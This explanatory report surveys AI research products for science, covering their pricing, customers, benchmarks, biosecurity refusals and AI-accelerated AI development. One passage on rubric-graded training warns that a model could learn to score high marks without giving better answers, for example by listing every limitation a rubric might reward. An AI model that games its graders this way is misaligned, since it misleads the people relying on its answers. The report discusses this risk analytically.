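| Prism | January 2026 | Scientific writing in LaTeX | Free at launch with a personal ChatGPT account |
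| GPT-Rosalind | April 2026 | Biology and drug discovery | Approved organisations, which have paid by use since 5 October |
| Gemini for Science | May 2026 | Hypotheses, literature and computation | Includes a free top usage tier for 10,000 scientists |
| Claude Science | June 2026 | A workbench for analysis and writing | Claude's paid plans, with discounts for academic laboratories |

Before Anthropic launched its life sciences product, scientists mostly used Claude for single tasks, such as writing statistical code or summarising papers. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* sets out a wider aim of supporting the whole process from early discovery to selling a drug. With the new product, Claude can answer a question about a laboratory's past work and link to the original experiment in Benchling, where the laboratory keeps its records. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences,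 said the company wants a meaningful percentage of the world's life science work to run on Claude, as already happens with coding (Newsio, 2025).

Claude Science runs on Anthropic's existing models, according to The Tech Portal, whereas GPT-Rosalind is a separate model, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A laboratory choosing between them is therefore partly deciding whether it wants better software around a general model or a more specialised model. The difference has narrowed since OpenAI added its own workbench, which OpenAI's *Rosalind* still describes as a research preview.

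At first only approved business customers in the United States could use GPT-Rosalind, and they paid nothing extra during the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI opened it to approved organisations worldwide on 11 September. These organisations can build internal research tools on it but can't put it in products for their own customers, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026). For example, a drug company could use it to rank its own compounds, but a software company couldn't sell that service to other laboratories.

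### Drug companies

Drug companies want medicines to reach patients sooner and fewer candidates to fail. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the United States, where a drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from the discovery of a biological target to approval. Only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds. Because so much time and money is at stake, even a small improvement could justify spending heavily on software.

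Many of the largest companies have signed up to use research models. Sanofi, AbbVie and Genmab were early users of Claude for Life Sciences, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025). *OpenAI Enters the AI-Bio Arms Race with GPT-Rosalind* (LabCritics, 2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the non-profit Allen Institute as launch partners for GPT-Rosalind. Novo Nordisk works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Allen Institute has used both companies' research products, so being on one company's customer list doesn't show that a customer chose its product over the other's.

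It doesn't show that the product works either. The claims about individual customers vary a great deal in how much they establish:

| Customer | Reported result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Claude cut clinical study documentation from more than ten weeks to ten minutes | The company's own measurement of one task |
| A brain tumour group at the University of California, San Francisco | Claude Science cut analysis to about a tenth of the previous time | A user's estimate, though the group checked the results |
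| Bristol Myers Squibb | AI screens every small-molecule candidate before laboratory tests | A description of use |
| Sanofi | Most employees use Claude daily | A usage figure |
| Amgen | GPT-Rosalind has the "potential to accelerate" its work | A partner's hope |

Novo Nordisk's reduction from ten weeks to ten minutes is the most striking result, but it concerns paperwork rather than drug discovery. McKay points out in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration* that the result comes from internal metrics. Ten minutes is too short to read and approve a long clinical report, so it presumably covers only drafting. If the ten weeks included reviewing the draft and waiting for colleagues, the two figures don't measure the same job.

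Novo Nordisk has been more cautious about GPT-Rosalind. Its head of AI for research, quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), welcomes the chance to "explore" how the model could support drug discovery. He describes a trial and gives no figures for time saved or candidates found.

Anthropic's launch examples have a similar weakness. Jérôme Lecoq of the Allen Institute said that a long literature review could take his team two years, but that with Claude Science he now has about ten reviews. Reviewer agents checked the citations, and his team is still improving those agents with help from experts. If the two years covers finishing a review and the ten reviews are still drafts, the comparison exaggerates the gain. Anthropic also chose which testers to feature, so their results probably aren't typical.

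Drug companies have to trust a supplier with valuable secrets, and Anthropic's own move into biology makes that trust harder. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that develops AI for drug discovery, for about $400 million in stock. In June it announced its own preclinical drug programmes, which cover the work before tests in people and focus on neglected diseases (Reuters, via CNA). In September, Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company had also set up a laboratory.

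*Anthropic悄悄建起生物实验室！Claude指挥机器人做实验，AI制药再进一步* (李) summarises the Reuters investigation. Two people familiar with the matter said customers might fear that Anthropic would benefit from their drug data, despite its promise to keep that data separate. Kauderer-Abrams acknowledged the concern and said it was one reason Anthropic avoids clinical trials and works in areas the industry neglects. This limits direct competition for now, but Anthropic could change its strategy after customers have come to depend on its software.

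### What a task costs

Developers that charge by use usually charge per token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists gpt-rosalind-research at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Input includes the instructions, any documents and the results of commands, while output includes the text and code the model writes.

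Suppose the microbiologist works for a company with access, and she asks an agent to compare her bacterium's genes with those of its relatives. If the task uses 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, it costs

2 × $5 + 0.2 × $25 = $15

The bill may be lower because an agent often resends the same material at every step, and OpenAI charges only $0.50 per million tokens for repeated input it has stored. If 1.5 million of the input tokens qualified for this rate, the task would cost $8.25.

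A newer model, gpt-6-rosalind, costs more. One version of OpenAI's price page lists it at $10 for input and $50 for output, which would make the original task cost $30. Another version lists it at $15 and $75, which would make the task cost $45. The page with the lower price also includes more recent models, so OpenAI has probably cut the price. At the lower price, gpt-6-rosalind costs the same as GPT-6 Astra, a general model, so approved customers would pay nothing extra for the specialisation.

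If the microbiologist costs her employer $60 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, $15 pays for 15 minutes of her time. But she also has to check the analysis. If that takes an hour, the total cost rises to $75, and the agent saves money only if she would have needed more than an hour and 15 minutes to do the work herself.

If half of the runs are unusable, and she has to check each one to find out, she will need two on average and a usable result will cost $150. Halving the checking time would save $30 a run, twice as much as making the model free. A company with expensive staff should therefore care more about reliability and checking time than about the price of tokens.

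Checking the output of longer projects also costs more than producing it. Edison Scientific charged $200 for a run of Kosmos when it launched the system in 2025. If an expert needed half an hour to check each of the 25 claims in a typical discovery, the checking would cost $750 at the same hourly rate.

### Universities and individual researchers

Academics want many of the same tools, but they have smaller budgets and often buy software with short-term grants. Anthropic includes Claude Science in its Pro and Max subscriptions, so a scientist can pay for it without waiting for her university. Laboratories at universities and non-profit institutes can also get discounted seats on the Team plan. Total university spending on AI would be hard to calculate because departments and researchers buy their own subscriptions in addition to those their institutions buy.

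Many researchers will pay nothing for now. OpenAI planned to give 10,000 people free access through ChatGPT for Academic Researchers in the summer of 2026 and expand to 100,000 through 2027. Each approved researcher can invite up to four collaborators, who count towards the total. If they all invited four, 20,000 of the 100,000 accounts would go to approved researchers and the rest to collaborators.

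The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to support outside research. That sum also includes OpenAI's work with American national laboratories and $50 million for NextGenAI, a scheme for research institutions. Even if the remaining $200 million or so all went to the free accounts, it would come to about $2,000 per person. The accounts could cost OpenAI less than that, since serving an extra user usually costs a company less than it charges.

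Google is offering 10,000 scientists free use of Antigravity, its platform for AI agents, at the highest usage level. Kohli and Matias describe add-ons that connect the agents to more than 30 life science databases. Anthropic chose to give more support to fewer projects, offering up to 50 projects as much as $30,000 each in credits to use between September and December 2026. The credits total at most $1.5 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every 24 minutes, on average, in the first half of the year.

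Developers have several reasons to give researchers free access. OpenAI says researchers' feedback will help it understand where its models fall short, and Anthropic says working with laboratories helps it identify new uses for Claude. Free access can also create future customers. A doctoral student who writes all her analysis code with Codex may ask for it when she joins a drug company. A discovery that a well-known academic makes with a developer's model is also good publicity, particularly if other scientists are sceptical of the developer's own claims.

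The companies also say they want to spread the benefits of AI, and these motives are compatible. Scientists risk coming to rely on free credits that are temporary. Before building a five-year project around them, a laboratory should work out what the same use would cost at the normal price and whether another model could do the same work.

### Governments

Governments want faster research in areas such as energy, health and defence, and some want to depend less on foreign technology. The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers can train models and run AI agents.

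The order didn't provide new money. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investments to support the mission. It also signed cooperation agreements, rather than purchase contracts, with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI counts its Genesis work towards its own $250 million commitment, so the developers are both supporters of the programme and potential suppliers. Los Alamos National Laboratory is also working with OpenAI on using AI to design proteins and catalysts.

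Other governments started comparable programmes around the same time:

- The European Union launched a pilot of RAISE, which is meant to pool computing power, data and research funding across Europe, with €107 million.
- The United Kingdom published an AI for Science Strategy with up to £137 million of support.
- China's "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, puts science first among the areas in which it wants to spread AI.

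The European and British sums are each smaller than OpenAI's commitment, though much of OpenAI's contribution is presumably access to its own products. These announcements also leave out some government spending on research models, such as a Claude subscription that a university scientist buys with a public grant.

Public announcements are fairly good evidence of what a government has promised, but weaker evidence of demand for language models, because some or all of the money could go to computers, data, training and specialised scientific models instead.

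### Investors and start-ups

Investors have put large sums into companies that want to automate more of the scientific process. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced $300 million in initial funding in September 2025. It plans to have AI design new materials and robots test them. Lila Sciences, which is building automated laboratories for several sciences, had raised about $550 million by October 2025. Edison Scientific, the FutureHouse spin-off behind Kosmos, raised $70 million in December 2025.

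These investors are mostly buying the chance of a valuable discovery or a large future market. Periodic and Lila also need more money than a company that only sells software because they have laboratories. Their own experiments could give them data that rivals can't download, but equipment is expensive and a materials test takes time even when a robot does it. A large funding round shows that investors were optimistic, but not that scientists have benefited.

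Far more money has gone to the developers of general models. Anthropic alone had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to its prospectus, which thezvi reviews in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Research is only one of the uses from which investors expect a return. MedCity News' *Anthropic Launches Claude Science to Court Pharma Ahead of IPO* describes Claude Science as part of the company's effort to earn revenue outside coding before going public.

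Anthropic expects AI to greatly speed up progress in medicine and potentially cure diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, according to Anthropic's prospectus as quoted in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026). *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (CBS News) reports that, after its record share offering in November, the company must now show investors that it can keep growing and make a profit.

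No major developer appears to publish its revenue from research customers, so outsiders can't tell how much of that revenue has come from biology so far. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, was the best chance yet to find out. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the filing gives total revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had brought in at least $10 million.

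These figures sort customers by size, so they don't show what drug companies or universities spend. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, but the company didn't name them. Even with a full list of customers, a large bill from a drug company wouldn't necessarily mean that its scientists use Claude much, because drug companies also use it for sales, regulatory documents and ordinary programming.

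Rapid growth could also hide a small research business. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If coding makes a company's total revenue grow that fast, its research revenue could double and still become a much smaller share of the total.

### What researchers want improved

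Anthropic interviewed researchers in several fields and found that 91 per cent wanted more AI in their research, while 79 per cent named trust and reliability as the main barrier. *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) cites these figures to promote the product and doesn't describe how the company chose the interviewees. AI enthusiasts were probably more likely to take part, so the 91 per cent figure is less convincing than the 79 per cent figure.

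The same guide cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 78 per cent of leaders in drug and medical technology companies expected AI to play a central role in major change in 2026. Only 14 per cent said they had fully implemented it in daily work. Some of the gap must come from the time large companies take to adopt any new software, but doubts about reliability would also make managers cautious.

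Accuracy is the most obvious request, because errors use up the time the model was supposed to save. Traceable sources make the remaining errors quicker to find. If the microbiologist can click from a claim to the relevant paragraph or spreadsheet cell, she may be able to check it in a minute. Claude Science keeps the code, software environment and message history behind each figure. These records help a colleague find out how the figure was made, though they don't guarantee that the analysis was sensible.

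Researchers also need to be able to repeat an analysis and get the same result, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. R&D World raised this problem with Yunyun Wang of OpenAI, who replied that such a model can still write workflows that give the same result every time. For example, the microbiologist could ask a model to write her curve-fitting program once, then save it and run it on every dataset, so that another researcher could repeat her calculation exactly.

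Specialised tools matter because scientific data often come in formats that a general chatbot handles poorly. A biologist may need to rotate a protein structure or inspect one position in a DNA sequence, which a written description doesn't allow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added viewers for such files. These features may help a laboratory more than a slightly better model would, especially if its scientists spend hours moving data between programs.

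Privacy determines whether some researchers can use a model at all. Hospitals have patient records to protect, companies have unpatented compounds, and academics have unpublished ideas. Claude Science can run on a laboratory's own computers, so large datasets can stay there, but it still sends Claude the context needed for each step. If that context includes a patient's details or the structure of a secret compound, keeping the rest of the data in the laboratory doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train on data from its free academic accounts. That helps, but researchers with strict confidentiality rules also need to know who can access the data and how long the company keeps it.

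### How much faster could drug development become?

Better software can shorten only the parts of drug development that depend on information and organisation. At the launch of Claude Science, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan said AI could almost eliminate informational delays and significantly reduce operational ones, but that the biological work, experiments in cells, animals and people, accounts for about 60 per cent of the timeline. MedCity News reports his estimate that AI tools could cut the time to approve a drug from roughly 12 years to seven or eight.

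That estimate looks close to the best case. If 60 per cent of 12 years is biological delay, 7.2 years remain even if everything else becomes instant. To reach eight years, AI would have to remove four of the other 4.8 years, and to reach seven it would have to remove all of them and slightly shorten the biological delay. Narasimhan sits on Anthropic's board, so he has a reason to be optimistic about its products, which makes his warning about biology more persuasive than his forecast.

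He also suggested that AI could double the industry's success rate, from around 8 per cent to 16. Companies would then need about six candidates for each approved drug instead of 12 or 13, which could save a great deal of money even if each trial took as long as before. But this depends on choosing the right biological target, a problem that Narasimhan said AI has largely not solved. A drug can hit its target perfectly and still fail because the target has little effect on the disease.

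Chris Boerner, the chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, likewise warned the industry against promising too much, such as a cure for cancer in our lifetime. He said his own company was on course to beat its target of cutting development cycle times by 30 per cent, though outsiders can't yet check that. A model that chose better drug targets would probably be worth much more to his company than one that only wrote documents faster, but it could take years of clinical trials to find out whether the choices were good.

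## How does this demand change what developers train models to do?

Developers respond to researchers' needs mainly by turning pieces of scientific work into problems with a scoring rule. They use some of these problems to train their next model and others to test it. OpenAI has described this process in some detail, though it has published much more about the tests than about the training. In its results so far, extra training for biology has raised scores much less than moving to a newer general model.

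### From a complaint to a training task

Suppose several drug companies complain that coding agents drop cultures that failed to grow, as the microbiologist's agent might have done. To fix this, the developer needs a task in which dropping them gives the wrong answer. A scientist could simulate 12 cultures of normal bacteria, which grow at an average rate of 0.30 per hour, and 12 of altered bacteria. Eight of the altered cultures also average 0.30, and the other four don't grow. The average for all 12 altered cultures is 0.20 (8 × 0.30 / 12), but an agent that drops the four failures will report 0.30 and conclude that the gene makes no difference.

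A program can now score every attempt, and reinforcement learning can favour those that kept the failures. The developer would write many varied tasks like this, since a model trained on only one might learn never to drop anything. The developer would then test the new model on problems that weren't in its training, release it and wait for further complaints.

OpenAI has publicly taken several of these steps. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) explains that the company asked practising life scientists which kinds of work they do most often and sorted the answers into seven groups, including data analysis and experimental design. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the first GPT-Rosalind on common biology workflows. Yunyun Wang, who leads the product, said the model was meant to help with datasets too large for one researcher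 to take in and with the many specialised subfields.

Less is publicly known about the training tasks. At the launch, OpenAI said it could keep training and evaluating its biology models "against real scientific tasks", but it didn't describe those tasks or name the people who wrote them. The evidence that scientists write tasks for OpenAI comes from its benchmarks. The company probably gets training tasks in much the same way, but this is an inference.

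Customers' projects would provide realistic tasks, but they are often confidential, and OpenAI doesn't by default train on data from its free academic accounts. Feedback can be enough to start the process, because a developer doesn't need to see the microbiologist's spreadsheet to learn that its agent omits cultures.

### Turning judgement into a score

Many research tasks don't have a single number that a program can check. LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026, instead grades answers with rubrics, which list specific things a good answer should contain. It has 750 tasks, written by 173 scientists with doctoral-level training and industry experience, and an average of 25 criteria per task. For the copper project, a rubric might give points for suggesting that the microbiologist put the deleted gene back and check whether the bacterium's tolerance returns.

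An answer passes if it earns at least 70 per cent of the points. According to *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), outside experts designed the rubrics, a separate group validated them, and GPT-5.5 marks the answers. OpenAI also asked 453 experts who hadn't written any tasks to judge the benchmark, and they rated the tasks realistic 98 per cent of the time.

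Once a scientist has written a rubric, a model can use it to mark thousands of answers. Those marks could then be used as scores for reinforcement learning on tasks that are otherwise hard to check, such as planning an experiment. The risk is that the trained model learns to get high marks without giving better answers. For example, it might list every limitation that a rubric could mention, whether or not it matters.

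### What research benchmarks measure

Developers keep needing new benchmarks because models become too good for the old ones. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by doctoral-level experts, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent in 2023, well below the experts' 70. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92 per cent, according to *FrontierScience* (2026). GPQA is saturated, meaning the best models score so highly that its scores no longer separate them.

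Models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in 2026. In July OpenAI reported scores of 72.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September. But the same model solved only two of 68 open conjectures in its main run on Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, so a near-perfect score on a fixed set of problems doesn't mean a model has mastered the field.

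The table gives an example of the work in each of six benchmarks, with the most recent clearly labelled score:

| Benchmark | Example of the work | Built by | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving a research-level mathematics problem with a definite answer | Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (QbitAI) |
| FrontierScience | Deriving the types of electrostatic wave in a plasma | OpenAI | 77% on Olympiad questions and 25% on research questions, GPT-5.2 (*FrontierScience*) |
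| LABBench2 | Designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment | An outside group | GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks (OpenAI) |
| BixBench | Analysing biological data files to answer a question | An outside group | 75.1%, GPT-Rosalind (The Decoder) |
| LifeSciBench | Giving the exact DNA sequence needed for a gene edit | OpenAI | 36.1%, GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) |
| GeneBench-Pro | Estimating a couple's genetic risk from messy test data | OpenAI | 31.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (OpenAI) |

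The FrontierScience scores date from the benchmark's launch and predate several newer models, but they still show how much the type of question matters. The Olympiad questions resemble science competition questions, while the research questions are closer to part of a real project. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* quotes an expert who had spent about three weeks on mathematics similar to the plasma question. Giving GPT-5.2 more computing time raised its research score from 18 to 25 per cent, according to The Decoder.

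LifeSciBench scores depend heavily on the form of the task. GPT-Rosalind passed 45 per cent of text-only tasks, 28 per cent of those with attached files or web links, and 15 per cent of those that required a number. The last figure is low partly because a slightly wrong number fails outright. Such strict grading can reflect real lab work, since a slightly wrong piece of DNA may be useless to the scientist who ordered it.

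### A GeneBench-Pro problem

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes in detail one of the benchmark's 129 problems, which concerns an invented disease gene, DRX1. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene, and even then the chance is one in four. A person of African ancestry has tested negative, but the test misses some carriers. The agent gets five tables of data and has to estimate the chance that this person is a carrier, and the risk to a child if the other parent comes from a given list of people.

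The test is particularly bad at detecting one type of fault, a deletion, in people of African ancestry. An agent that calculates a single detection rate for everyone will therefore get the wrong answer. So will one that looks only at the possible partners who have been through testing, because they aren't typical of the whole list. The correct chance that the person is a carrier is 3.96 per cent. The published answer for the child implies that about 28 per cent of the people on the list are carriers, so the risk is

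0.0396 × 0.28 × 1/4 ≈ 0.0028

or about one in 360.

Half of the problems involve six or more decisions like these, and a mistake in any one usually spoils the result. A moderate improvement in judgement can therefore raise the score a lot. An agent that made each of six independent decisions correctly 81 per cent of the time would solve 28 per cent of the problems (0.81⁶), about what GPT-5.6 Sol scored without the more expensive Pro mode (28.7 per cent). At 90 per cent per decision, it would solve 53 per cent.

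Li and Ho found that models often notice a warning sign in the data but don't change their analysis to deal with it. Training on similar problems could plausibly help, because the data are simulated and a program can check the final answer.

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) cites reviewers' estimates that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, or $4,000 to $8,000 at $200 an hour. A model's attempt costs several dollars. But real data come without an answer key, so paying to check the model's answer would reduce the difference in cost.

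### Faulty questions and home-made tests

Hard questions are difficult to write, and their answer keys often contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In GeneBench-Pro, a reviewer found that the reference solution to one problem used the wrong version of a standard statistical method, so agents that used the right version could have failed. OpenAI withdrew three of the original GeneBench's 103 problems for fatal faults and substantially redesigned 54. Outside experts reviewed 82 of GeneBench-Pro's 129 problems, and the other 47 may contain faults that such a review would have caught.

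If ten of a benchmark's 100 answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score 90. A model that scores 95 must have reproduced some of the mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the answers in training. A two-point difference between models near the top of such a benchmark would be almost meaningless. An incorrect answer key does even more damage in training, because the model is rewarded for giving the wrong answer.

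Small differences in how companies run a test can also affect the comparison. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on a biology test from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent because the model had been able to search the web during the test and the models it was compared with had not.

A company that reports its own score on a benchmark it built has an advantage, since it knows better than its rivals which skills the benchmark tests. OpenAI built three of the six benchmarks in the table, and Buntz points out that the company left Claude out of its published LifeSciBench comparison. OpenAI did test Claude on GeneBench-Pro, where Opus 4.8 scored 16 per cent. It used its own models to make the GeneBench-Pro problems harder during development, which could have biased the benchmark against those models.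 It has also given 50 of the problems to the independent firm Artificial Analysis, and independent results will be more convincing than OpenAI's ranking.

### Specialised or general training?

GPT-Rosalind is the best test so far of whether demand from biologists leads to specialised skill. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company made the June version by training GPT-5.5 further, so the two models' scores show roughly what the extra training added:

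| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 25.1% | 27.5% | 2.4 points |
| GeneBench (analysis of genetic data) | 20.4% | 21.6% | 1.2 points |
| LabWorkBench (effects of changes to laboratory protocols) | 55.8% | 63.2% | 7.4 points |
| LifeSciBench (a range of industry tasks) | 25.7% | 36.1% | 10.4 points |

OpenAI built all four benchmarks. It calls the specialised model's performance in medicinal chemistry "industry-leading", but the general model scored only 2.4 points lower. Specialisation did make the model more efficient, particularly on GeneBench, where it used 31 per cent fewer tokens.

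GPT-Rosalind gained the most on LifeSciBench, where another model grades answers against rubrics, and the least on GeneBench, where answers have to match a known result. The extra training may have improved its calculations less than its presentation, teaching it to give the clear recommendations and caveats that experts like. That would still be useful to a drug company. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told R&D World that the new model had deeper knowledge of biochemistry but that the workflows in its Codex plugins "will run well with GPT-5.5".

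The next version dispensed with specialised training altogether. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released on 30 October, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the numbers that determine the model's behaviour are identical. OpenAI added no further training data or fine-tuning. The two products differ only in which questions they answer and who can use them. Even so, Infobae reports large gains over GPT-Rosalind-5.5:

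- in medicinal chemistry, from 28.9 to 49.6 per cent
- in the analysis of genetic data, from 16.7 to 37.7 per cent
- on tasks from practising scientists, from 44.0 to 61.3 per cent.

These scores for the older model differ from the ones OpenAI published in June, so the tests or their settings have probably changed. But in the October comparison, the new general model gained about 21 points in medicinal chemistry, almost nine times what specialisation had added to GPT-5.5.

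Demand from biologists may still have shaped GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have included biology tasks in the general model's training from the start, in which case a separate biology model would have little left to learn. The October scores can't show whether OpenAI did this.

Claude Science also runs on general models. Google's science tools use Gemini, and Google describes them as a general system for many disciplines, though life scientists have tested them most thoroughly. Much of the tailoring is in the databases, file viewers and other software around the model. This helps developers because each improvement to the general model benefits every customer.

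General models have also started to compete with systems such as AlphaFold, which aren't language models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that its latest models, using only reasoning and ordinary code, matched or beat specialised protein models on most of the computational tasks tested. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five targets. But specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so those results don't show that GPT-6.2 could have succeeded alone. The general models were also clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure, so the microbiologist should keep using a structure-prediction model for her copper pump.

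### Does research training improve other skills?

Developers would have a much stronger reason to train on research tasks if doing so also made their models better at other things. For example, an agent that learns to question messy genetic data could plausibly become more careful with a company's accounts, since both jobs involve noticing an anomaly and changing the plan.

GPT-Rosalind provides little support for this. Its June system card describes its abilities outside biology as comparable to GPT-5.5's, which suggests that the extra biology training neither helped nor harmed them much. This is weak evidence because the training was incremental. OpenAI also didn't publish scores for the other abilities, so a small improvement in programming, for example, would have gone unreported.

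Some evidence also suggests that skill in one area doesn't automatically carry over to another. OpenAI found that open models such as GLM-5.2 lagged much further behind its own on GeneBench-Pro than would be expected from their coding scores, and concluded that these models are more specialised for coding. That is reasonable, but the comparison comes from a rival's benchmark, and the models differ in many other ways, including size.

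A better test would be to train two copies of the same model with the same amount of computing power, one on research problems and the other on, say, ordinary office work. If the copy trained on research did better at programming or accounting, the research training would be a likely cause. Without such a comparison, it is plausible but unproven that research training makes models better in general.

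### Refusals and trusted access

Researchers want models that answer difficult questions about biology, but some of the answers could help people do harm. For example, immune cells use copper to help kill bacteria, so a question about making a bacterium more tolerant of copper could come from someone cleaning up a mine or from someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous. Computer security has the same problem, because a model can help both defenders and attackers find flaws.

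Developers deal with this partly by training models to refuse and partly through trusted access, which limits a model or capability to organisations they have vetted. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should favour people who defend against biological threats, and that vetting makes this possible. The company rates GPT-Rosalind-6's biological and chemical capability as high, one level below the top of its scale. It rates the model's cybersecurity capability at the top level, as it does GPT-6 Astra's.

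Refusals can greatly limit what a researcher gets from a model. Infobae reports results from a test of knowledge relevant to biological risks, which OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. When OpenAI scored each model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts, with no credit for refusals, Astra got 63.3 per cent right and GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3 per cent. Since the models have the same weights, the gap must come mainly from the limits on what they answer. Refusals should be much rarer in ordinary biology, because this test concentrates on sensitive subjects.

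Even vetted customers face more refusals than before. The earlier GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused only 1.8 per cent of the questions. OpenAI may have become more cautious because the new model knows more. The company also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate how much capability the safety training could be hiding. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85 per cent, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability.

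Knowledge tests don't measure how much a model would help someone carry out an attack. The 2025 laboratory trial doesn't settle the question either, because it tested only novices and older models. OpenAI therefore has to weigh frequent but usually small setbacks for researchers against a rare harm that could be enormous. People can reasonably disagree about where to set the limit, but restricting the most sensitive answers seems sensible while there is so little evidence about current models.

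Getting approval to use GPT-Rosalind-6 also takes work. An organisation must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and proper control over who can access it. It must also have a qualified person review the model's results before they inform an experiment or publication. Software that calls the model through OpenAI's API needs separate approval. A large drug company already has lawyers and security staff who can handle these requirements, but a five-person laboratory may not.

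OpenAI has made access cheaper for some smaller groups. *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026) describes an academic plan that gives selected laboratories up to 30 free accounts for up to a year. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use for defensive projects such as monitoring outbreaks. Both programs lower the price but still require an application. A scientist without an eligible institution would have to use the general model and accept its refusals, even if her work is harmless.

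## Does better research assistance speed up AI development itself?

Better research assistance probably does speed up AI development, mainly because AI developers' own staff use the tools. In November 2026 METR, the non-profit that ran the developer trials, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the speedup. The estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company. There is much less evidence that demand from biologists or economists has sped up AI development.

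### Money, skills and the developers' own use

Suppose the microbiologist's employer subscribes to a research agent. The subscription could speed up AI development, the research and engineering that improve AI systems, in three ways. The subscription fee helps the developer buy computing power. The developer may train its next model on problems like the microbiologist's, and the model may learn skills that also help to improve AI. The developer's own researchers can use the same agent.

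Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eight times a year in 2026. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that outside investors fund most of the developers' spending. Research customers may help persuade those investors, but their share of revenue isn't public. METR is also confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computing power, so although revenue may have helped sustain that growth, it doesn't explain why progress sped up.

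The skills that AI developers and other users need overlap most in programming. An agent that companies buy to fix their business software can also fix the software that trains a model. The Decoder reports that an earlier version of Claude sped up a piece of training code by a factor of 3, and a later version by a factor of 52. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results. Success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. AI researchers want that skill, and so do scientists in many other fields. Knowing more about gene editing seems less likely to help anyone train a model, and OpenAI's extra biology training left GPT-Rosalind's other abilities about the same.

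The developers' own use is much better documented, because they keep records of it and have published some of them.

### What the developers measure

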